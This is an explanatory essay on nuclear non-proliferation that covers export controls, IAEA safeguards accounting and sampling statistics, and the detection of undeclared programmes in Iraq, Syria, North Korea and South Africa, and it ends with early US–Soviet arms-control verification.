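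Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He finds that 14 countries succeeded with "a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons and rely less on denying them technology.

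The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2012, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* and an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that getting a bomb had become slower. By his count, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about 17. Only three of the ten programmes that began after 1970 had produced a bomb. He attributed this mostly to bad management, especially by rulers who interfered with their scientists and demanded quick results. His argument counters the idea that modest technical means are enough to build a bomb, but he sees export controls as only part of the explanation.

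Albright and Hinderstein offer more direct support for controls. They think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan's network. They also report that the South African company tried and failed to make the P-2's steel rotors, and that Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble its plant even if the network had survived. However, Kemp's claim is about a simpler machine than the P-2. And since a government in a hurry will buy what it can, Iran's purchases do not prove that it could not have built such a machine itself.

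The two sides partly measure different things. Kemp looks at whether countries managed to develop a centrifuge, and Hymans at whether they ended up with a bomb. A country with one working centrifuge still has to build many more, keep them running together, supply them with uranium gas and design a weapon, and it could fail at any of these steps. Shortages of parts probably do the most damage in badly run programmes, which have trouble finding substitutes. If so, controls can delay a government like Libya's by years, but they do little to slow a competent one that is willing to start small.

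Robichaud's essay in Asterisk notes that the CIA listed ten potential nuclear states after India's test, and that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb since. Supporters of export controls can cite this as evidence, but so can Kemp if, as Robichaud argues, most of the other states on the list chose not to build one.

### Chokepoints and home production

Controls work best at a chokepoint, a product that the buyer needs and only a few suppliers can make. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and the United States needed to persuade only one government to cancel the sale. Inverters were harder to control because more countries could make them. Britain identified five other countries that made suitable inverters and six more that might. It thought a further group, including India, China and Brazil, could also make them, but did not approach those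 countries. By 2001 an ordinary engineering firm in Malaysia could produce centrifuge parts in bulk.

A chokepoint can disappear as industry spreads. Governments can add more goods to the control list, but each addition covers more firms and more harmless sales, and officials have to find the few dangerous sales among them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore limits its dual-use list to items that are "significant" and "controllable". American controls on advanced AI chips also depend on a small number of suppliers.

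Refusing a sale gives the buyer a reason to make the product at home. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, and Indian engineers went on to build reactors of the Canadian type themselves. Libya's order from Khan included machine tools for a workshop that could make centrifuge parts. Home production usually takes longer and costs more, which helps governments trying to slow a programme down. But a supplier can require inspection as a condition of selling a reactor, and it loses that leverage when a country builds its own. That country may also start to export, as Pakistan did through Khan.

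Supplier countries have tried to reduce this incentive. They invited newer exporters such as Argentina, Brazil and South Korea to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, partly because countries outside it had long called it a cartel. In 2012, according to the group's *The History of the NSG*, members added a paragraph to their guidelines that supports access to nuclear fuel for peaceful uses. A country that can count on buying fuel has less need for its own enrichment plant, though this does little to dissuade a government that wants one for other reasons.

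## Accounting for declared nuclear material

A government that sells a reactor on condition of inspection relies on the IAEA to confirm, year after year, that the buyer still has the nuclear material. The work resembles a stock audit. Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use for weapons or for an unknown purpose. They now also search for undeclared sites, but the IAEA (2014) has affirmed that accounting and its on-site verification remain at the core of safeguards.

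### Plant designs and books

A state must notify the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. It fills in a questionnaire on the layout, the amount and flow of nuclear material, and how the operator will measure it. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the plant matches the declared design, and may repeat the check until the agency confirms that the plant is decommissioned. An undeclared pipe could carry material past the measuring points. Inspectors can spot such a pipe most easily during construction, before shielding covers the pipework. The agency also tries to reach designers earlier. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, announced a training day on safeguards for new types of reactor at the agency's symposium that year.

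The agency uses the plant's design to divide it into material balance areas. Each area is a part of the plant, or sometimes the whole plant, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. If an area's records do not match its stock, the agency knows where to look.

At most reactors and stores, the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them, and a missing one is obvious. Enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing plants handle uranium and plutonium in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid. This material can't be counted as items until it is in containers, so the accounts depend on measurement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers adapting item-counting methods to inventories of AI chips.

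The operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state reports the changes to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A reactor uses up uranium-235 and makes plutonium while it runs, and the operator calculates both amounts from the energy the reactor has produced. Inspectors can compare the result with the plant's operating records. Agency staff also match each reported shipment with the receipt another plant or country has reported, and send governments the results twice a year.

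Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. It does not cover mines or ore mills, although a state with an Additional Protocol has to report them.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the agency has set a minimum amount they should be able to detect, called the significant quantity, and a time within which they should detect it, called the timeliness goal. The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing. The timeliness goal is based on the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Its glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA) lists these estimates.

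| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium; highly enriched uranium in fresh form | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

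The 75 kg of uranium-235 in the last row is the amount in about 2.1 tonnes of typical reactor fuel. The agency has put more weight on the quantity than on the timing in its yearly evaluations, according to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute.

Critics consider both standards too generous. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the agency's figures to a fraction of their size. The one-month goal is also longer than the agency's own estimates of the time needed to turn metal or compounds into bomb parts, so a state could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Under an older edition of the glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*,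 detection times should roughly match conversion times, which the one-month goal does not do.

In the agency's defence, its estimates assume a state that has already built and tested every plant it needs and made all the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. A state that still had to build and test plants or make parts after the diversion would need much longer. But a government planning a diversion would probably do that work beforehand, in secret, and timely detection matters most against such a government.

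### Checking the stock

About once a year the operator stops or slows the plant, measures all the nuclear material in it and closes its accounts. Inspectors come at the same time to verify the result, and they also visit between these checks at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at such plants and usually a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. They may go only to agreed points in the plant and see only the relevant records.

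Inspectors can quickly check whether a container's contents roughly match its label by weighing it and using gamma-ray detectors to measure uranium enrichment or neutron counters to estimate the amount of plutonium. Spent fuel in a cooling pond gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can view from above with a special instrument. For greater precision, they send small samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to partner laboratories. The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, Xinhua reports.

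Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item, so they choose some at random. The number to choose is

n = N(1 − b^(x/M))

where N is the number of items, x the material in each, M the amount whose loss they want to detect, and b the chance of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept.

Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter must empty four cans. If inspectors check a fraction f of the cans, the chance of missing any one empty can is about 1 − f, and the chance of missing all four is about (1 − f)⁴. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, (1 − f)⁴ must equal 0.1, so f = 0.438 and inspectors must check 88 cans. The exact chance of missing all four is then 9.6 per cent, slightly lower than the formula gives.

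The agency also works with lower detection levels. A 50 per cent chance of detection would require checking 32 cans, and a 20 per cent chance only 11. These levels may be enough to deter a state that fears exposure, but a check that finds nothing would be weak evidence that nothing is missing. If the agency halved the significant quantity to 4 kg, a diverter would need to take only two cans, and inspectors would have to check more cans (137) to keep the 90 per cent chance.

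The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a tampered can when they measure it. A can with a few per cent missing might pass a quick test, but a diverter who took so little from each can would have to open many of them. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

Two plants could also share the same material, so that inspectors count it twice. To prevent this, the agency can inspect both plants at the same time. At some fuel factories, inspectors instead arrive at short notice on a random day and compare the material there with the production data that the operator continually files in an electronic mailbox.

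### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors seal a container after measuring it so that they don't have to measure it again. They loop a wire or an optical fibre through the lid and lock its ends into a device that shows damage if anyone opens it. Simple seals carry a unique number and markings so that nobody can swap them for copies. Inspectors check these seals on the spot or send them to Vienna. Electronic seals monitor the loop constantly and log every opening.

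Cameras cover places where sealing is impractical, such as a pond where cranes move fuel. Radiation detectors count spent fuel bundles as they come out of reactors that refuel while running. Where the state agrees, some of this equipment sends encrypted data to Vienna, so staff can notice a fault before the next visit.

The aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been since inspectors last measured it. A seal can show only that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, not how much material is inside. If the record breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again. This can be slow and expensive for stored spent fuel, so the agency normally uses two independent devices where remeasurement would be difficult.

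A broken seal or a gap in camera footage does not prove that anyone has taken nuclear material. A worker may have knocked the seal off or cut it in an emergency, and the camera may have lost power.

### Material unaccounted for

When the operator has closed the books, the agency calculates the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the plant produces, and shipments include measured waste. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and finds 517 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

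In a store of separate items, the amount of material recorded minus the amount found should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or a missing item. In a bulk plant the difference is hardly ever zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

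Accounting becomes difficult in a large plant. For reprocessing plants that separate plutonium, the agency expects a standard error of 1 per cent, a figure based on operating experience up to the 1970s. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have a standard error of 80 kg. This is a simplification, because the true error depends on every measurement in the balance.

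If the agency accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing, it must set the alarm at 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set it off only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result down as up. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger, or about 264 kg in total, which is 33 significant quantities.

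If one significant quantity (8 kg) were missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing. To detect that loss reliably, the operator would have to measure more than thirty times as accurately. In practice the agency usually accepts a false-alarm rate of only about 1 per cent, because an alarm may cast suspicion on an innocent state. The smallest loss it could reliably detect then rises to about 318 kg.

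The problem is much smaller at other plants. The expected error is 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants and 0.5 per cent at plants that make plutonium fuel, though it reaches 25 per cent for waste stored separately. Most sites handle items that inspectors can count. Japan is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons that has built a commercial reprocessing plant on this scale.

The calculation also starts from the operator's figures, so an operator could falsify the records to make them balance. To guard against this, inspectors compare the declared amounts with their own measurements and calculate their own estimate of the material unaccounted for.

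### Closing the gap

The operator can strike a balance more often than once a year. In the example plant, about 667 kg passes through each month. With the same 1 per cent error, the standard error for the month is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. That is nearly three significant quantities, compared with 33 for an annual balance. With a weekly balance, they could detect a loss of about 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity.

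These figures apply to material that disappears within a single period, but someone could instead take a little each month. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the loss that inspectors could reliably detect over a year is about 76 kg. But a badly calibrated scale repeats the same error every month, and the yearly figure remains at 264 kg. Each extra balance also requires an estimate of the material inside the running equipment, which adds another error. And twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in almost half of all years.

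At a large reprocessing plant the agency therefore relies heavily on surveillance as well as accounting. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the routes plutonium could leave by, and inspectors witness important operations, sometimes around the clock. Anyone diverting plutonium would have to get it past them as well as hide the loss in the accounts. This makes diversion much harder than the figure of 264 kg suggests, but nobody can calculate the overall chance of detection in the same way, because it depends on whether inspectors have thought of every route.

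The standard safeguards agreement limits the time inspectors can spend at each facility. For an ordinary reactor, the limit is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant with a large amount of plutonium, it is 30 times the square root of the stock or throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. At 8,000 kg, the limit is nearly 2,700 inspector-days, enough to keep seven inspectors there every day of the year. Doubling the size of the plant would double the measurement error in kilograms but raise the limit by only 41 per cent.

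### When the figures do not match

When material appears to be missing, inspectors and the operator first check for mistakes rather than assume theft. They look for wrong entries and faulty instruments, remeasure the material and, if necessary, check more items. The state may have to file a special report, as the IAEA (2025) asked Iran to do after the attacks on its nuclear sites. If the explanations are still inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the places inspectors usually visit.

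Discrepancies in nuclear material accounts can take years to resolve. At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made fuel from plutonium and uranium powder, some of the powder settled inside the sealed boxes where the work took place. By 1994 the operator had a discrepancy of about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities. The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the figure public. The operator and the IAEA said that the material was still in the equipment, where instruments could measure it only roughly. The operator took the boxes apart and recovered most of it, reportedly at a cost of about $100 million, and by late 1996 the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

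In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received in spent fuel, a shortfall of about 3 per cent. Reactor operators had calculated the expected amount, and nobody had measured it directly. Further study attributed much of the gap to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed, which left 59 kg unexplained. Nobody has produced evidence of theft at the plant. But if an innocent gap of 206 kg can take years to explain, a real diversion of that size might have gone unresolved for just as long.

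In April 2005 the operator of THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, found about 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. It had leaked from a cracked pipe, probably since the previous summer. The pipe led to a tank that hung free so that staff could weigh its contents for the accounts, and years of movement had cracked the pipe. Staff had missed or ignored signs of the leak, and they sent a camera into the cell only after the plant's material accountants reported that the figures did not match.

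No plutonium left the building, and the operator recovered the liquid. The accountants had noticed a problem that the production staff had missed, which counts in favour of accounting. But 20 significant quantities had been in the wrong place for perhaps eight months, far longer than the timeliness goals for plutonium allow. The leak was also easier to detect than a diversion would be, because nobody was trying to hide it. Britain has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA was not responsible for comprehensive safeguards at the plant, and European Union inspectors from Euratom oversaw its accounts.

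### Inspectors, money and workload

The IAEA reports that it made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2025 it made slightly fewer visits to a larger number of sites, according to Sada El-Balad. Sites average about two visits a year, but the visits are unevenly spread because a plutonium plant needs far more attention than a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium.

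Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports. That is only about 11 days per site, and the time inside plants was shorter because the agency normally counts travel and rest. The nearly 2,700 inspector-days allowed at the example plant would equal almost a fifth of the worldwide total.

The IAEA has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). Roughly a third of them work on safeguards, if that number has not changed much since the pandemic years. The regular safeguards budget in those years was little more than €100,000 per site. The agency has said in a brochure (IAEA) that its funding has not kept pace with demand. It expects more work as countries build reactors, and the amount of material under safeguards increases every year.

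The agency saves effort by adapting inspections to each state. By the end of 2019 it had individual plans for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements (IAEA (2020)). If it has found no sign of undeclared activity in a state with an Additional Protocol, it can inspect some declared plants there less intensively. The checks on declared material then depend partly on the harder judgement that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

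States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most routine safeguards. In 2005 the agency's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the original version, of which there were 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

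## Finding undeclared nuclear sites

Iraq spent most of the 1980s on a secret nuclear bomb programme, partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors and found all of it. The bomb programme came to light within a year of that inspection.

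### How inspectors missed the Iraqi programme

Outsiders learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all nuclear weapons work and let IAEA inspectors go anywhere. In June, using American intelligence and a defector's account, inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying large magnets, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. The magnets came from machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically. Oak Ridge had used this method in 1945, but the United States had dropped it as wasteful, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. In September the inspectors found documents on bomb design. When they refused to hand the documents over, Iraq held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

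Iraq's own machines had enriched only small amounts of uranium, none of it to weapon grade. After invading Kuwait, the government also planned to remove the highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel. Baker reports that it dropped the plan because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. The inspectors' finding in November 1990 was correct, since the fuel was still there. But they visited about every six months, and Iraq might have removed the uranium and made a bomb core between visits.

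The inspectors missed the larger programme because their rules did not require them to look for it. The standard safeguards agreement, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, limited routine visits to declared plants. It also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but by 1991 the agency had never used one to search for a hidden plant.

Experts cited by Baker give four reasons for this gap, though he notes that they offer little evidence. The negotiators expected national intelligence services to notice any secret plant and report it. They thought few states could build a complete secret supply chain, from ore to bomb material. The agency had no good method of finding hidden plants. And governments would not accept inspectors who could go wherever they liked. According to an agency history that Baker quotes, even short-notice visits would have looked like "inadmissible infractions of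 national sovereignty". Commercial interests also narrowed the rules. The big uranium producers, for example, opposed safeguards on mining.

The first assumption was wrong in Iraq's case, because Western intelligence had also missed most of the programme. The second and third were reasonable in 1970 but became less so as industry spread and laboratory methods improved. Nobody revised the rules because, before Iraq's was discovered, no member's secret programme was known to have got far.

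### New methods and the Additional Protocol

Rafael Grossi, now the agency's head, once said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The agency first looked for powers it already had. Baker finds that changes needing only a majority vote, such as new inspection technology, came quickly, while changes that each state had to ratify took years longer.

One early change was to make states submit plant designs sooner. They had usually sent these no later than 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material, when building was well advanced. In 1992 the agency's board moved the deadline to the decision to build, where it remains today. Building a plant without this notice is therefore a violation, even if the plant is empty. The rule still needs the state's cooperation, and in November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors see one of its enrichment plants or the plans for it,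 according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Environmental sampling gave inspectors their first physical way to detect work that a state had not reported. Enrichment and reprocessing release particles too small to see, which settle on walls, floors and machines and are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends it to a laboratory, which measures the isotopes in individual particles. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 4 per cent uranium-235 and a particle contains 60 per cent, the state has to explain the difference.

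However, a uranium particle does not show where it came from or who made it. Samples from Iran in 2003 contained highly enriched uranium, and the agency later concluded that most of it had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. And inspectors can take samples only at places they have already decided to visit.

To choose those places, the agency built up a staff of analysts. They compare what the state has declared with scientific papers, news reports, records of trade in nuclear equipment and commercial satellite images, which the agency began to use in the 1990s. If a laboratory published research on a process its government says it does not use, for example, the agency would ask about it.

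The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to report much more than they did under the old agreements: all buildings on a nuclear site, uranium mines and mills, research on the fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material, closed-down plants, and workshops that make equipment such as centrifuges. This makes a programme harder to hide, because a false declaration has to be consistent across many more places, any of which may be checked. If inspectors find an undeclared centrifuge workshop, they no longer have to find uranium in it to show that the state broke its promise.

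Inspectors may visit the reported places on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice for other buildings at a site where they are already working. They may also ask to go anywhere else in the country, but at first only to take environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that says it cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency another way, for instance at a neighbouring site. Early drafts allowed sampling almost anywhere for any purpose, but governments narrowed this because they worried that it was intrusive and might conflict with their constitutions. The Protocol also forbids the agency to check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason to visit.

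The Protocol is voluntary for most states. NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, notes that the treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia is unusual in requiring its members to have a Protocol. At the end of 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had no Protocol in force, including Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria.

### From an anomaly to a conclusion in Syria

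An investigation usually begins with something unexplained, such as an odd building in a satellite image or a purchase with no obvious civilian use. The agency asks the state to explain. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency asks for documents and a visit, takes samples, and compares the results with the explanation. It may then close the matter, keep asking, or report to its board, which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The agency can act when it cannot verify that a state has kept its agreement, even without proof that the state is building a bomb, but in practice it usually waits for fairly clear evidence.

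The agency went through all these steps in Syria, which had no Additional Protocol. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Seven months later, the United States told the agency that the building had been a reactor. By the time inspectors got there, in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up another building. The inspectors' samples contained processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli bombs.

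The agency also asked about large purchases of barite, a mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. As Baker recounts, Syria answered that hospitals needed it for radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Deliveries had also stopped at Syria's request after the bombing. Barite purchases alone can't prove that a reactor existed, but Syria's false explanation gave the agency more reason to suspect one. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the board found Syria in non-compliance. The agency never used its right to demand a special inspection, and for years it made almost no progress.

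In August 2026 Syria's new government let inspectors back in. The agency then established that the old government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant that made fuel and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). It also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly as reactor fuel, Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026) reports. That is more than seven times the 10 tonnes the agency counts as a significant quantity, and Syria had kept it from inspectors for about two decades. The board closed the case on 9 September. The agency's 2011 judgement was right, but its powers under the old agreement were not enough to find the fuel.

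### Tips from intelligence services

The agency normally learns of undeclared sites from governments, as it did with the reactor in Syria. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency had investigated what proved to be undeclared plants, and found no case in which its ordinary procedures had identified the site first. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, intelligence services had told it where to look, and in Iraq it had special powers from the Security Council. Intelligence services have spies, intercepted communications and sharper satellite images, and the agency has none of these.

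Governments do not have to share what they know. They may withhold it to protect a source or, like Israel in 2007, because they would rather bomb a plant than have it inspected. They can also be wrong. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. By then its inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than three months and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that there had been no such programme.

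Baker suggests that inspecting a site is useful even when an intelligence service already knows about it, because other governments give inspectors' findings more weight than a rival's accusation, which they have good reason to distrust. Checking a tip can also clear the accused state, as the forged documents show. But inspectors can check a tip only if the agency has the right to visit the site, which is why Baker thinks tips have been of limited use in states without an Additional Protocol.

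### North Korea's plutonium, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let a safeguards agreement take effect until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant where this had happened.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium by reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from nothing. The ratio of americium to plutonium-241 therefore shows when the plutonium was separated. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples should have given the same date, but they pointed to separate periods of work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from it.

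American satellite images showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. Samples from them might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The samples proved that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium it had left out. Dating the samples could show how often North Korea had separated plutonium, but gave little indication of how much it separated each time. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms, while American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The reactor's used fuel rods held better evidence, because measuring selected rods would have shown whether North Korea had replaced the fuel earlier. In 1994 North Korea unloaded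 the reactor without keeping track of where each rod had been, which destroyed most of that evidence.

### South Africa's production records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT. It took them apart, joined the treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium without saying what the uranium had been for. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993. The agency then had to judge whether the declared stock included all the uranium from an enrichment plant that had started up in the 1970s.

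Inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the result with South Africa's declaration. They also examined what was left of the weapons programme and spoke to people who had worked in it. South Africa let them visit places it had not listed. The inspectors concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's production and found no sign that anything was missing.

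Inspectors could not completely rule out that South Africa had kept some enriched uranium undeclared. Part of their check was to subtract the uranium-235 left in the waste from the amount that went into the plant, which should give the amount in the product. But there was a lot of waste, with little uranium-235 in it, so small measurement errors mattered. In 250 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the share of uranium-235 amounts to 25 kg, which is one significant quantity. South Africa had also destroyed many of the weapons documents before de Klerk's speech. The agency's confidence therefore rested partly on how the government behaved. A government this open probably had little left to hide, but the same records from a less cooperative one would have been much less convincing.

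### Who found the secret programmes

Baker counts seven states that sought nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The table adds Taiwan, which he leaves out although it ratified the treaty in 1970, and three states whose programmes ran outside the treaty. India and Israel are not in the table because their programmes began earlier.

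| State | NPT member at the time | Who found the programme, and how | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | From 1975 | American officials, mainly from its attempts to buy equipment in the 1970s | Plans, and talks on buying a reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan | Yes | American intelligence, with an informant inside the programme until 1988 | A research reactor and laboratory work on plutonium |
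| Yugoslavia | Yes | Former participants and researchers, after it had ended | Laboratory work |
| Pakistan | No | Western intelligence, from its purchases in the late 1970s | Went on to build bombs |
| South Africa | No | A Soviet satellite saw a test site in 1977; the government disclosed the bombs in 1993 | Six bombs, dismantled before disclosure |
| Brazil | No | A new civilian government, which exposed it in 1990 | Small-scale enrichment and a shaft for a test |
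| Iraq | Yes | Inspectors with special powers after the 1991 war, helped by intelligence and defectors | Small amounts of low-enriched uranium, and work on a bomb design |
| North Korea | From 1985 | IAEA samples and American satellite images, 1992–93 | An unknown amount of plutonium; it tested a bomb in 2006, after leaving the NPT |
| Iran | Yes | Western intelligence and an exile group, 2002 | An enrichment plant under construction |
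| Libya | Yes | American and British intelligence, through the Khan network, 2003 | A few centrifuges and documents for a bomb |
| Syria | Yes | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | A reactor under construction |

North Korea is the only case in which the agency's ordinary inspections supplied the first firm proof of undeclared nuclear activity. Purchases abroad exposed several of the other cases. Export controls can therefore help detect such activity, a benefit that the number of shipments stopped does not measure.

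Routine accounting for nuclear material is probably part of the reason these programmes were hidden at undeclared sites. Baker found no state that had tried to take a significant quantity of material from an inspected plant, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to use inspected material. Governments that wanted a bomb mostly built secret plants instead, which cost more and took longer.

### How good the detection record is

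Baker concludes that the strongest system, a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. The programmes that inspectors missed belonged to states without a Protocol. But he also says the Protocol is "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. He knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while a Protocol applied to it. The only known case of a weapons effort under a Protocol is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three undeclared places and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

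One success is weak evidence of how likely the system is to detect secret programmes. A system that missed half of them would still have an even chance of catching the only one it faced. Iran is also a doubtful example of such a success. When Baker wrote, nobody outside Iran could say how long the activities had gone unnoticed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) has since assessed that the sites belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran first applied the Protocol at the end of 2003. The inspectors therefore found traces of an old programme more than fifteen years later, which is better evidence of how long particles last than of how quickly the system would catch a new plant.

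States also choose whether to accept the Protocol, and a government planning to cheat has a reason to refuse. The clean record may partly reflect which states signed, so it is poor evidence of what would happen if a government determined to cheat did sign. The Protocol would still be useful, because other governments can look more closely at states that refuse it.

Baker thinks there are probably not many nuclear programmes that nobody has found. A government that succeeds usually wants others to know, because a secret bomb deters nobody, and new leaders often expose what their predecessors did. This argument is persuasive for finished bombs, though Israel and South Africa both kept quiet about theirs. It is weaker for programmes that stopped early, since no one gains much by revealing them. In 2004, as it prepared its first declarations under the Protocol, South Korea disclosed that its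 scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and it might never have disclosed this without the Protocol.

The IAEA's own conclusions are more cautious than the claim that there has been no known failure. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol, including Morocco for the first time. It was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared in another 61, and it could draw no conclusion about the last one, which still had an outdated small quantities protocol. The total remained 75 in 2025.

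The backlog has hardly changed in years. According to Baker, it was 62 states in 2019 and 60 in 2021. New states join it about as fast as others leave, and a state can also lose the wider conclusion for reasons beyond its control. The European Union noted that Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although they found no sign of a weapons programme there.

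## Checking weapons and tests without revealing secrets

IAEA inspections do not cover the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest arsenals, first agreed to limit them in 1972. Each then had to check the other's compliance without revealing its own secrets.

### Counting missiles by satellite

For the first fifteen years both countries relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. An American satellite could photograph a Soviet missile silo during the months it took to dig, and shipyards building missile submarines were easy to spot. The SALT I agreements of 1972 therefore capped the number of silos and submarine launch tubes. Neither country let inspectors in, but each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from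 them.

Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone, and SALT I did not limit warheads. During the 1970s both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed under the cap.

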